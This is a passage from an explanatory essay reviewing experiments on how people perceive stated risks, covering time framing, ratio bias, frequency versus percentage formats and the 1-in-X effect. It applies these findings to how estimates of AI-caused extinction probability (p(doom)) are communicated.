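A speaker can also make a small probability easier to notice by stating it for a longer period. In the 1970s, few American motorists wore seat belts, though most knew that belts save lives. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated that about 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. They thought that drivers considered one trip at a time. People can't worry about everything, and chances this small are obvious ones to ignore. Experience also discourages belt use, because a driver who leaves the belt off saves a little effort and almost always arrives safely.

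Over a lifetime the figures look quite different. An average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of driving. If the risk is the same on every trip and the trips are independent, the lifetime chances are

- death: 1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 1 percent
- at least one disabling injury: 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000 ≈ 33 percent.

Slovic and his colleagues showed 79 people, most of them students, the figures for either a single trip or a lifetime. In the single-trip group, 10 percent thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39 percent of the lifetime group expected to wear one more often. A law requiring seat belts or air bags was favoured by 78 percent of the lifetime group and 54 percent of the single-trip group.

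The two groups also received different advice. The single-trip group read that seat belts were "just not necessary" because the probabilities were so small, while the lifetime group read that wearing them was "quite important". We can't tell how much of the difference came from the time period and how much from the advice. The participants also only predicted their behaviour, and Slovic and colleagues doubted whether the new attitude would last through many more safe trips.

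Over 40,000 trips the chance of injury adds up, but so does the nuisance of buckling up. If a seat belt is worth wearing over a lifetime, it is therefore worth wearing on an average trip. A driver who changes her mind after seeing the lifetime figure must have misjudged the single trip, the lifetime, or both, most likely by treating the risk of a single trip as zero.

The evidence on floods is clearer. In two studies reported in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found that people saw more danger when the flood risk was given for a longer period, such as 30 years, than for one year. People's own experience of floods also affected how they interpreted the figures. In a third study, people who had looked at photographs of houses in a flooded region perceived more risk than a control group.

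The size of the effect is available only second-hand, from Yadav's *Interpretation of Risk Communication using Affect and Availability Heuristics*, a student project in India that repeated the studies and plots the original ratings next to new ones. When there was no diagram, Keller's participants apparently rated a flood risk of 1 percent a year at about 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the same risk at about 6.3 when it was given as 26 percent in 30 years. The difference therefore comes from presentation. The standard deviation was about 2.4, so the effect size (g) was roughly 0.3, between small and medium.

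Yadav also asked 148 students about earthquakes. Those who read "1 percent each year" gave an average rating of 3.7, while those who read "33 percent in 40 years" gave 6.7. The average for "55 percent in 80 years" was also 6.7, so the longer period and larger number did not raise the rating further. The groups were small and the project was not a published study, but the original ratings that Yadav plots level off in the same way.

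Longer periods have since become common in public information about floods. First Street's *Flood Factor probabilities* explains that its ratings for American homes include the chance of flooding in a single year and the chance of at least one flood in the next 15 or 30 years.

Extinction can happen only once, but the calculation works in the same way. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, given that it hasn't already happened. Humanity survives any one year with probability 0.99, and survives ten years in a row with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.904. The chance of extinction within ten years is therefore

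1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096,

or 9.6 percent. Within twenty years it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18.2 percent.

Three people who all think the risk is a constant 1 percent a year could warn of a 1 percent chance, about 10 percent and nearly 20 percent, because they have one, ten and twenty years in mind. A listener who doesn't know which period each person means can't tell whether they disagree. Nobody knows whether the yearly risk from AI is constant. It might rise as systems become more capable or fall as people learn to control them, so dividing a long-term p(doom) evenly among the years may be misleading.

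### Hearing 1, 10 or 20 percent alone and together

If people judge a stated chance of extinction the way they judge the risk at a chemical plant, someone who sees only "10 percent" may react much like someone who sees only "1 percent" or "20 percent". A person who sees all three should find 20 percent the most worrying and 1 percent the least. The easiest test would be to give one figure to each of three groups and all three figures to a fourth. The ratings for 1 and 20 percent should then differ much more within the fourth group than between the groups that saw only one figure.

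When news reports quote several experts, an estimate of 10 percent might alarm someone who has just heard 1 percent but relieve someone who has just heard 50 percent. Comparison with a familiar risk, such as that of flying, could also make a single estimate easier to judge.

There are good reasons, however, to expect people to be more sensitive to the difference between 1 and 20 percent than to the differences in the chemical plant experiments. People rarely use a probability of 1 in 10 million, but they see percentages in weather forecasts, sales and exam results, and they know the scale runs from 0 to 100. Even without a comparison, many people can tell that 20 percent is a substantial chance and that 1 percent is not. The absolute difference is also much larger. Going from 1 to 20 percent adds 19 percentage points, whereas going from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 adds less than a thousandth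 of a percentage point.

Separate groups can respond to differences in percentages when the difference is extreme and the stakes are modest, as they did with the $20 penalty in the electric shock experiment. There is less evidence about the range from 1 to 20 percent. In a farm management game that Slovic and colleagues describe, 45 percent of players insured against a loss with a 1 percent chance, 49 percent against one with a 10 percent chance and 73 percent against one with a 25 percent chance. But as the chance rose from 1 to 10 percent, the size of the loss fell from $49,500 to $4,950, which kept the expected loss the same. The game therefore doesn't show how players would have responded to the probability alone.

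Being familiar with percentages also isn't enough to know how high a chance of extinction has to be before it is alarming. Most of people's experience with percentages comes from far less serious events. Someone who leaves her umbrella at home when there is a 10 percent chance of rain may have learned to think of 10 percent as "probably not", and may think of a 10 percent chance of extinction the same way.

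## Ratio bias and denominator neglect in the jelly bean and death-toll experiments

A listener who takes "10 percent" to mean "probably not" may find "10 in 100" harder to dismiss, although the two chances are equal. In many experiments, a chance seems larger when it is expressed in larger numbers, so 10 in 100 seems more likely than 1 in 10. Psychologists call this ratio bias. A common explanation is denominator neglect, in which people focus on the number of cases (the 10) and give too little weight to the total (the 100).

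### Choosing the worse bowl

Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, offered people $1 each time they drew a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. The small bowl held 10 beans, one of them red, which gave a 10 percent chance of winning. The large bowl held 100 beans, 5 to 9 of them red, so the chance was never more than 9 percent.

Many people chose the large bowl anyway. In *Innumeracy and incentives* (Dale, Rudski and colleagues, 2007), 61 percent preferred it with 9 red beans and 40 percent with 7. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* reports that a majority also preferred it with 8. Drawing from a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 instead of 1 in 10 lowers the chance of winning by three percentage points, which costs 3 cents a draw on average. The participants said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a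 better chance with more red beans.

Neither caution nor a strong dislike of the outcome can justify choosing the jelly bean bowl with the worse odds, because both bowls offered the same dollar prize and people could compare them directly. By contrast, a person who overpays for insurance may be sensibly cautious, and a person who pays a lot to avoid a shock may really hate shocks.

Denes-Raj and Epstein also found that the bias was weaker when drawing a red bean meant losing $1. That version is closer to a warning, since the red beans stand for harm. The better-known result about winning may therefore exaggerate how strongly ratio bias affects people who hear about a danger.

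Dale and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kirkpatrick and Epstein in which people had the same chance of winning $8 from either of two sets, 1 in 10 or 10 in 100. Drawing from the larger set cost 10 cents, which reduced its expected value from 80 cents to 70, but a substantial share of people paid to do so.

These early experiments couldn't separate a preference for larger numbers from boredom or carelessness, which also lead people to choose badly. Dale's team therefore had college students each make 300 choices on a computer between an urn of 10 marbles and an urn of 100. The small urn was better in some trials (1 in 10 against 7 in 100) and the large urn in others (1 in 10 against 13 in 100). Students who were merely careless would make mistakes equally often in both cases.

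The students chose the wrong urn 41 percent of the time when the small urn was better and 24.5 percent of the time when the large urn was better. This difference shows that ratio bias is real. But the students made the 24.5 percent of errors when the bias should have helped them choose correctly, so a good part of the original 40 and 61 percent may also be ordinary error.

### When 1,286 deaths seem worse than 24 in 100

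Yamagishi (1997), in *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%*, found a similar pattern in how people rate causes of death. As Price and Matthews (2009) explain in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, his participants thought cancer was riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read that it kills 24.14 people out of 100. The two death rates are

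- 1,286 ÷ 10,000 = 12.86 percent
- 24.14 ÷ 100 = 24.14 percent.

With the same denominator, the two death rates are 1,286 and 2,414 in 10,000, so the one that people rated as less risky was almost 1.9 times as high.

In *A methodological approach to ratio bias* (Passerini, Macchi and Bagassi, 2012), each participant rated death rates expressed both as deaths per 100 and as deaths per 10,000. The ratings were consistently higher for deaths per 10,000, whatever the actual rate. Seeing several death rates didn't prevent this, probably because the change of denominator made them hard to compare. The decimals may also have made a difference, because 0.14 of a person is hard to picture.

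The denominator can also be a period of time. Price and Matthews describe a study by Bonner and Newell, who told people either that cancer kills 100 Australians a day or that it kills 36,500 a year. Most people rated causes of death as riskier when they read the yearly figure, although about a third did the opposite. The death rate was the same in both versions, whereas a longer period in a flood warning changes the probability itself.

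### Whether to discharge Mr Jones

The students in these experiments had little reason to care about marbles. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who make such judgements as part of their profession, to judge whether patients would harm someone within six months of leaving a psychiatric hospital.

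Peters (2020), in *Affect and Deliberation*, reproduces one of the tasks. The clinicians read about a patient, James Jones, whom a respected psychologist had assessed. One group read that patients similar to him had a 20 percent probability of committing an act of violence in the first several months after discharge. The other group read that 20 of every 100 patients similar to him would commit such an act. The clinicians then said whether they would recommend discharging him.

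| Wording | Share who would refuse discharge |
|---|---|
| 20 percent probability | 21.3% |
| 20 of every 100 patients | 40.6% |

A patient's chance of staying in hospital would nearly double because of the way a colleague had written the number.

Other clinicians wrote down what came to mind when they considered the question. Those who had read "10%" wrote things like "Very few people are violent" and "Probably won't hurt anyone, though". Those who had read "1 out of 10" wrote "He could be the 1 out of 10" and "Some guy going crazy and killing people". Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2003) conclude in *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* that a percentage makes people imagine one patient who will probably harm nobody, while a frequency makes them imagine violent patients. These frightening images make the risk seem greater.

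It isn't obvious which group of clinicians made the mistake. A supervisor who discharges 100 patients like Mr Jones should expect 20 of them to become violent, and clinicians may have been more likely to keep this in mind when they read the frequency than when they read the percentage. The experiment shows only that the two groups can't both have been responding to the probability alone.

### Images, attention and overlapping classes

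Seymour Epstein, who ran the jelly bean experiments, explained ratio bias by distinguishing fast, emotional thinking, which is good with concrete things such as red beans, from slow, deliberate thinking, which can handle ratios. People can use both at once, which would explain how someone can know that the small bowl is better and still feel drawn to the large one. Slovic and colleagues describe ratio bias as "imaging the numerator". If mental images cause the bias, a vivid story should be even more persuasive than a frequency. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Hendrickx and others in which warnings worked better as vivid scenarios than as frequencies.

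Price and Matthews give an explanation that doesn't need emotion. They think people put too much weight on whichever part of a ratio stands out, and that this need not be the numerator. In one experiment, 29 students imagined that they had eaten contaminated food or had contaminated drinking water. The question gave the chance of serious illness, 1 or 20 percent, and the number of people exposed, from 1 to 1,000. The students' gut feeling about their own chance of illness fell as the number exposed rose, although the size of the crowd had no bearing on it. (They did respond strongly to the difference between 1 and 20 percent, but each of them saw both.)

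The same effect appeared when students imagined a lottery in which the people selected would win or lose $50. It disappeared when Price and Matthews also stated how many people would be selected. When they stated how many people a health threat would affect but not how many were exposed, the effect reversed, and larger numbers made the risk seem greater. So people can neglect the numerator as well as the denominator.

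The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd offer a third explanation, that people have trouble with overlapping classes. Furlan's doctoral thesis on reasoning illustrates this with a question for children. Shown seven cows and three horses, most children under about 10 say there are more cows than animals. They know what an animal is, but they have trouble counting the cows twice, once as cows and once as animals, so they compare the cows with the horses instead. Adults make the same kind of mistake on slightly harder problems. In the same way, a red bean counts both as a red bean and as one of the hundred. On this account, people understand ratios but fail to apply them when they lose track of this overlap, and rely instead on the fact that 9 red beans are more than 1.

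Epstein's account differs from Reyna and Brainerd's in what it predicts when the chance of winning is high. If people choose between 9 winning tickets in 10 and 90 in 100, Epstein expects the bias to vanish, because the appeal of larger numbers competes with the ease of grasping small ones. Reyna and Brainerd expect people to still prefer 90 in 100. Both accounts predict the usual bias when the chance is low, so experiments with probabilities between 1 and 20 percent can't distinguish between them.

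The decisions about Mr Jones are better evidence about the role of images. Both groups of clinicians read the number 20, so a larger numerator can't explain the difference between them, but only one group read about 20 violent people. This favours the explanation by images, at least for percentages compared with "N in 100". Attention or overlapping classes may explain more of what happens when the numbers themselves grow, as in Yamagishi's experiment.

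### How much of the bias comes from the question

Passerini and colleagues suspected that some researchers' questions had encouraged the error. In one well-known problem, a man can enter a lottery with a small number of tickets or one with more tickets and the same chance of winning. Readers are told that although they know the proportions are identical, they "may have the feeling" that he is less likely to win one of the lotteries. They then choose the lottery they feel is more likely to produce a winning ticket, and they can't answer "no preference".

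With the original text, 10 of 31 students showed ratio bias when they answered for themselves before the draw. Passerini's team then removed the suggestive phrase, asked a more neutral question and added the missing answer. With these changes, only 1 of 31 students showed the bias, and 28 said the lotteries were equally good. In a later experiment whose only flaw was the missing answer, adding it made the bias disappear.

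This is strong evidence against the experiments in which the two chances were equal and the right answer was to have no preference. It is much weaker evidence against the others. The choice between 1 in 10 and 7 in 100 has a right answer, and many people still get it wrong. The clinicians who assessed Mr Jones each saw only one wording, so they had no options to be indifferent between.

### Numeracy, payment and pictures

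People with high numeracy are less prone to ratio bias. Corser, Voss and Jasper (2024), in *Do Errors on Classic Decision Biases Happen Fast or Slow?*, gave 172 undergraduates choices between trays of marbles. The more numerate students made fewer ratio-bias errors, and students who took longer also tended to do better. *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* reports that numeracy predicted performance on tasks including denominator neglect, independently of education, gender and age.

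A likely reason is that numerate people convert one notation into another, reading "20 in 100" as "20 percent". In a small study reported in slides from Decision Research, the Oregon institute where Slovic worked, less numerate participants rated a risk at 2.5 on average when they read it as a probability and between 3.7 and 3.9 when they read it as a frequency. Highly numerate participants' averages were also between 3.7 and 3.9 for both versions. The less numerate participants therefore differed from the others because they worried less about the probability, not because they worried more about the frequency.

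Paying people to choose well doesn't seem to remove the bias. Some of the students in the urn experiment earned 10 cents for each red marble in one half of the 300 rounds and nothing in the other half. They chose the better urn more often when they were paid, even though they had little to gain. If all 300 rounds had been paid, a student who chose at random would have earned only about 30 cents less than one who chose perfectly. But Dale and colleagues found that the payments did not reduce the students' tendency to favour the urn with more marbles. Practice did reduce it among students whose pay stayed the same throughout. Their measure of bias fell by a third between the first 150 rounds and the last 150, though they made no fewer errors overall.

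Pictures can strengthen or weaken the bias. Price and Matthews describe research by Eric Stone and colleagues on two brands of toothpaste with different risks of gum disease. When people saw a bar graph of only the number of users who would get gum disease, they would pay a good deal more for the safer brand. When the graph also showed the total number of users of each brand, the extra amount they would pay was much smaller, about the same as when people read the risks as probabilities. An icon array, a grid of figures with the affected ones coloured, also shows the total, so it should make the denominator harder to ignore.

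### Side effects as percentages and as frequencies

*Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (Kube, Kelley and colleagues, 2026) compared frequencies and percentages in an online survey of 244 adults. Participants read about four invented medicines, each with one possible side effect, and estimated their own risk of having it on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Some read percentages and others read frequencies, and the text gave either the chance of having the side effect or the chance of avoiding it. The effect sizes in the table are approximations derived from the published test statistics.

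| Side effect | As a percentage | As a frequency | Increase in expected risk with frequencies (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 10% | 1 in 10 | 0.60 |
| Palpitations | 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.56 |
| Dizziness | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.36 |
| Headache | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.07 (not significant) |

The effect of frequencies was medium-sized at 10 and 1 percent and shrank as the side effect became rarer. This may be partly because participants could answer only in whole percentages, which couldn't capture small differences between very small risks.

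These frequencies all have a numerator of one, which may by itself raise perceived probability. But the people who read about avoiding the side effect saw frequencies such as "99 in 100", and the researchers found no significant evidence that the format affected them less. In that case the numerals are the same in both formats, as they were for Mr Jones, so a larger numerator can't explain the difference.

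In a cleaner comparison, *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that people perceived the same risk as 11 percentage points higher when it was written as "x in 100" than as a percentage, and 13 points higher when it was written as "x in 1,000". Switching from a percentage to a frequency therefore raised perceived risk much more than multiplying both numbers in the frequency by ten.

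Higher expectations did not change what people felt. Kube's team told 179 volunteers in a laboratory that a cream would relieve pain but might make them itch. The cream had no active ingredient, and only 11 percent reported itching. The wording of the warning made no significant difference. In another study of 110 people, the researchers stated a higher chance of itching, but the volunteers itched no more than a control group that wasn't warned. Because the warnings didn't cause itching, we can't tell from these two studies whether the wording would matter for a side effect that expectations do produce.

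### "10 percent", "10 in 100" and "800 million of 8 billion"

The results for COVID-19 and for Mr Jones suggest that people will see a 10 percent chance of extinction as higher if they read it as "10 in 100". The difference should be largest among less numerate people. "800 million of 8 billion people" is also 10 percent, but it should alarm people even more because the number of victims is enormous. Leaving out "of 8 billion" would probably alarm them most.

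This wording is misleading because it describes a different event. Mr Jones's clinicians could imagine 100 patients of whom 20 would become violent. Readers may likewise take "800 million of 8 billion" to mean that a tenth of humanity will certainly die and the rest will live. A person whose p(doom) is 10 percent believes there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will die, and that most likely nobody will.

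| | 800 million of 8 billion people die | 10 percent chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that there are any deaths | 100% | 10% |
| Survivors if there are deaths | 7.2 billion | none |
| Expected deaths | 800 million | 800 million |
| One person's chance of dying | 10% | 10% |

As the last two rows show, the wording is tempting because it gives the right expected number of deaths, and someone who cared only about her own survival would have no reason to distinguish the two cases. Someone who cares about other people does have a reason, such as a mother with two children. If the 800 million victims are a random tenth of humanity, the chance that all three of them die is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, and the chance that all three survive is about 73 percent. With a 10 percent risk of extinction, those chances are 10 percent and 90 percent. Unlike the death of a tenth of humanity,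 extinction would also rule out future generations.

The false reading could even reassure some people, because it leaves 7.2 billion survivors and a listener can count herself among them. In Price and Matthews's experiments, people felt safer when they knew that many others faced the same threat. That effect disappeared when they were also told the number of victims, so it may disappear here if 800 million deaths are mentioned.

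"10 in 100" avoids the problem only if the speaker explains what the 100 are, because many listeners will assume they are people. An accurate version is "in 10 of 100 equally likely futures, everyone dies". A listener might imagine the 90 futures in which humanity survives, so the frequency format could add less worry than it did about Mr Jones, or none.

Yamagishi's result gives a rough idea of how far notation could distort comparisons between experts. Participants judged a risk stated in larger numbers to be worse than one almost 1.9 times as high, so "1,000 in 10,000" might seem about as bad as "20 in 100", despite being half as likely. A change of notation is much less likely to make 1 percent seem worse than 20 percent. A researcher could test the main prediction by telling one group that the chance of extinction is 10 percent and another that everyone dies in 10 of 100 possible futures.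 If the two groups find extinction equally likely, the bias found with patients and side effects doesn't extend to an event that can happen only once.

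## "1 in 10" compared with "10 percent"

When people see only one of "1 in 10" and "10 in 100", they usually judge the probability to be higher if they see "1 in 10". Psychologists call this the 1-in-X effect, because it applies to ratios that start with 1. It is the opposite of what one would expect from people's tendency to choose the bowl with more red beans.

The definition compares two equal ratios. One has the form "1 in X", and the other multiplies both numbers by N:

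1/X = N/(N × X), for example 1/200 = 5/1,000 = 0.5 percent.

This definition does not involve percentages, and far fewer experiments have compared "1 in 10" with "10 percent". The results for ratios are therefore only indirect evidence about the choice most speakers face, which is between these two formats.

### Seven experiments with equal ratios

*The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, 2011) began with a study of 63 patients on the maternity ward of an Italian hospital. The women imagined they had bought a trip to Kenya and had just read the risk of catching malaria there, either as "1 in 200" or as "5 in 1,000". They then rated how likely and how severe they thought malaria was, and how much the risk would worry them.

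Women who read "1 in 200" rated their worry at 5.2 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for those who read "5 in 1,000". The "1 in 200" group also perceived the probability as higher, but the two groups considered malaria about equally severe. Differences in perceived probability accounted for most of the difference in worry, so Pighin and colleagues measured only perceived probability in the other six experiments.

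Each participant saw one version. The effect sizes in the table are approximations derived from the published test statistics.

| Risk | Participants | "1 in X" or smaller numbers | Larger numbers | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 63 | 1 in 200: 3.8 | 5 in 1,000: 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Hepatitis A | 80 | 1 in 200: 3.9 | 5 in 1,000: 2.9 | 0.93 |
| Down syndrome* | 100 | 1 in 12: 7.5 | 10 in 120: 6.2 | 0.48 |
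| Down syndrome | 66 | 3 in 48: 3.9 | 10 in 160: 3.7 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Domestic violence | 87 | 2 in 5: 5.0 | 40 in 100: 4.9 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Malaria, with a jar of balls as an analogy | 81 | 1 in 200: 3.7 | 5 in 1,000: 3.1 | 0.51 |
| Down syndrome,* no picture | 96 | 1 in 10: 7.4 | 10 in 100: 5.6 | 0.49 |
| Down syndrome,* with a picture | 96 | 1 in 10: 5.9 | 10 in 100: 6.0 | about 0 |

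*Rated from 1 to 11 instead of 1 to 7.

The result for 1 in 10 is the most relevant to p(doom). Its effect size is about 0.5 when calculated from the test statistic, but about 0.6 when calculated from the printed averages and standard deviations.

In the two experiments where neither ratio started with 1, the ratings hardly differed. Pighin and colleagues concluded that the effect comes from the 1-in-X form, not from smaller denominators in general. However, both experiments were small, and their combined 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a modest effect of smaller denominators is still possible.

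The picture, an icon array, appeared to remove the effect. With it, both groups gave ratings close to those of people who read "10 in 100" without a picture, which suggests that "1 in 10" was the format that distorted judgement. But the evidence that the picture made a difference is weak, because the result was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

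Pighin and colleagues also gave the malaria question to 56 hospital doctors, whose average rating was 4.5 for both versions. Experience with medical statistics may have protected them from the effect of the wording. But the confidence interval is wide enough to include a difference as large as the one among the patients.

### Replications

Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, repeated the comparison five times, and three of the results were not statistically significant. They then combined their results with those of Pighin's team, for a total of 11 comparisons and 1,131 participants. The pooled effect size was 0.42, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.54.

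If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.42 means about 66 percent of people who read "1 in X" rate the probability above the other group's average. The five new studies alone would presumably give a lower figure, since most of the original effects were larger.

People with low numeracy were no more susceptible to the effect than others, so poor arithmetic is an unlikely cause. Ratio bias, by contrast, is weaker in numerate people.

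None of these experiments could establish which format people misjudged, because a rating of 4 out of 7 is neither right nor wrong. Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *1-in-X” bias*, therefore asked some participants for numerical answers. They randomly divided 975 American online workers among five experiments. Everyone read about four trips, each with a risk of disease:

- Ebola in Sierra Leone: 1 in 83 or 2 in 166 (1.2 percent)
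- malaria in Kenya: 1 in 13 or 7 in 91 (7.7 percent)
- flu in Norway: 1 in 7 or 10 in 70 (14.3 percent)
- Lyme disease in Slovakia: 1 in 3 or 13 in 39 (33.3 percent).

In one experiment, participants answered on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", and the effect size was 0.63. In the other four, they answered on a scale from 0 to 100 percent or as a number out of 286, and the effect was much smaller. *‘1-in-X' Ratios Lead to Medical Probability Overestimation*, a conference abstract about the same experiments, reports 0.18, and the full manuscript reports 0.19. The effect was significant in only one of these four experiments.

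People overestimated the risk in both formats, by an average of 6.0 percentage points when they read "1 in X" and 3.5 points when they read the larger numbers. The four stated risks averaged 14.1 percent, so the average answers were about 20 and 18 percent. The difference between the formats was smaller than the error in either one.

Guessing could account for much of this overestimation. Suppose a sixth of the people who read "1 in X" guess, with an average guess of 50 percent, and everyone else answers correctly. The average error will be

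1/6 × (50 − 14.1) ≈ 6.0 points.

If just a tenth of the people who read the larger numbers guess, their average error will be 3.6 points, so a few extra confused readers would be enough to produce the difference between the formats.

Guessing can't explain the results on worded scales. Guesses pull an average towards the middle of the scale, which is 6 on a scale from 1 to 11, but people who read "1 in 12" or "1 in 10" gave average ratings of about 7.5. Participants in the 2018 experiments also found the two formats equally difficult.

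### Effects on decisions

Sirota and colleagues asked the same 975 people how likely they would be to cancel each trip. Those who read "1 in X" were slightly more inclined to cancel, with an effect size of 0.17. But the participants had just rated the probability, which may have made them pay more attention to it.

Sirota and Juanchich (2019) addressed this problem in *Ratio format shapes health decisions*, using three experiments with 1,912 British adults. They asked yes-or-no questions and put the decision first for some or all participants. One experiment concerned the trip to Kenya. In the other two, participants imagined that a doctor had offered them prednisolone, a steroid that could cause depression or hallucinations. The scenario reflected a real inconsistency, since the website of Britain's National Health Service gave this risk as "1 in 20" while the drug's leaflet gave it as "5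 in 100".

| Decision | Ratios | Perceived probability (1 to 11) | Chose to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the trip | 1 in 13 / 10 in 130 | 6.3 / 5.2 | 39.3% / 30.8% |
| Refuse the drug | 1 in 20 / 5 in 100 | 5.1 / 3.8 | 53.0% / 41.2% |
| Refuse the drug, question on the next page | 1 in 20 / 10 in 200 | 5.2 / 4.9 | 57.6% / 56.6% |

Across the three experiments, people perceived a risk as more probable when it was written as "1 in X" rather than as a percentage, with an effect size of 0.36. The odds of avoiding the risk were 1.32 times as high with "1 in X". In the two experiments where the format changed decisions, it seemed to do so by raising perceived probability.

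The third experiment found almost nothing, although its sample resembled the British population most closely.

Sirota and Juanchich say that "1 in X" led 12 more people per 100 to avoid the risk, but their percentages imply about 7. The higher figure looks like a mistake. Of the 951 people who saw the larger numbers, 414 avoided the risk and 537 did not, but the calculation also uses 537 as the number who avoided the risk in the other group.

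More recently, *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,318 people, which found the usual effect of "1 in X" on perceived probability but no effect on hypothetical yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to accept a treatment. People judged severe outcomes more likely than mild ones, and "1 in X" raised perceived probability by about the same amount for both. This is relevant to extinction because it suggests that a terrible outcome doesn't cancel the effect.

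The effect on choices was clearer with real money. In *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) gave 1,039 British participants £1 each. They could accept a small certain loss or enter a lottery with a 5 percent chance of losing the whole pound, an expected loss of 5 pence.

The table shows how many people chose the lottery in each of eight samples. Some participants had to rate the probability of losing before they chose.

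| Description of the lottery | Certain loss | Rated probability first | "1 in 20" | "5 in 100" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 5p | yes | 52% | 68% |
| Chance only | 5p | no | 60% | 75% |
| Tickets in a bowl | 5p | yes | 44% | 62% |
| Tickets in a bowl | 5p | no | 29% | 46% |
| Tickets and a picture | 5p | yes | 66% | 69% |
| Tickets and a picture | 5p | no | 47% | 68% |
| Tickets and a picture | 6p | no | 55% | 73% |
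| Tickets and a picture | 7p | no | 74% | 70% |

Overall, the odds of choosing the lottery were about 1.8 times as high when participants read "5 in 100" as when they read "1 in 20". When the alternative was a sure loss of 6 pence, the lottery was the better bet on average, but "1 in 20" still made people less likely to choose it. At 7 pence the effect disappeared. It may really stop there, but this could also be noise, because the eight results varied no more than expected by chance.

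These choices may have been easier to influence than medical decisions. When a sure loss equals the expected loss, many people are close to indifferent, and a slight change in how likely the loss seems can change their choice. Someone determined to treat her arthritis won't change her mind over such a small difference, and neither would a voter who already has firm opinions about AI.

### Comparisons with percentages

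The most direct evidence on "1 in 10" and "10 percent" comes from the survey on medicines by Kube, Kelley and colleagues. People expected more risk when they read a frequency than when they read a percentage, at both 10 and 1 percent. But they answered on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, so those who had read "10%" could repeat the number, while those who had read "1 in 10" had to convert it and could make mistakes. The difference might be smaller on a worded scale, where nobody can copy the answer.

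Dickson, Espa and colleagues (2024), in *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, used a worded scale to measure how large people thought an increase in immigration was. They surveyed a random sample of adults in the Italian city of Trento, of whom 27 percent responded, and analysed 534 answers. Some respondents read that the ratio of immigrants to residents had risen from 1 per 40 in 2001 to 1 per 15 in 2011, while others read that it had risen from 2.5 percent to 6.6 percent. Among those who saw ratios, 76.5 percent called the increase high or very high, compared with 54.1 percent of those who saw percentages.

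The effect size was about 0.46 when Dickson and colleagues treated the five answers as a numerical scale. People with strong numerical skills and people who viewed immigration favourably were just as affected as others. However, respondents were judging a change in the make-up of a population, not the chance of a single harmful event.

Pighin and colleagues' 2023 article describes a lottery experiment by Oudhoff and Timmermans in which more people wanted to buy a ticket when the chance of winning was stated as "1 in 27" than as "37 in 1000" or "3.7%". The effect of the format therefore isn't limited to harms.

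The 1-in-X experiments found fairly consistent effects on perceived probability but inconsistent effects on decisions. The review by Ancker, Benda and colleagues, part of a project called Making Numbers Meaningful, shows a similar contrast between perceptions and behaviour.

The difference between "10 percent" and "1 in 10" may combine two effects. Rewriting "10 percent" as "10 in 100" turns a percentage into a frequency, which raised perceived risk in the COVID-19 experiment. Shortening "10 in 100" to "1 in 10" then adds the 1-in-X effect. Adding the two effect sizes would be a mistake, because the medicines survey measured both steps at once and found a total effect of about 0.6.

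### Why "1 in 500" and "1 in 700" are hard to compare

A drug that harms 1 in 500 users is 1.4 times as risky as one that harms 1 in 700 (7 in 3,500 compared with 5 in 3,500), but a patient may think the second is more dangerous because 700 is the larger number. Pighin and colleagues (2011) cite earlier evidence that risks are harder to understand when the denominator changes and the numerator stays at 1.

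Even someone who ranks the drugs correctly can misjudge the size of the difference. Raising the denominator by 200 lowers a risk of 1 in 500 by less than 0.06 percentage points, to 1 in 700, but lowers a risk of 1 in 5 by 19.5 points, to 1 in 205.

Increases may seem larger in the 1-in-X format because people attend to the part of the number that changes. Dickson and colleagues use this theory, by Suk and others, to explain their result. In Trento, the denominator fell by 25, from 40 to 15, while the percentage rose by only 4.1 points.

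The theory makes a different prediction for higher probabilities. If p is the percentage, the denominator is X = 100/p, and its rate of change is

dX/dp = −100/p².

When a probability is written as "1 in N", N changes 100 times as fast as the percentage at 1 percent. The two change at the same rate at 10 percent, and N changes more slowly than the percentage above that.

| Increase in risk | Change in percentage | Change in denominator |
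|---|---|---|
| 1 percent to 10 percent | up 9 | down 90 |
| 10 percent to 20 percent | up 10 | down 5 |

If an expert's p(doom) rises from 1 to 10 percent, reporting the change as "from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10" should therefore cause more alarm than reporting it in percentages. If it rises from 10 to 20 percent, percentages may sound more alarming. Dickson and colleagues suggest that the effect could reverse in this range, but add that Suk and others found only that it weakened above 10 percent.

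### Possible causes

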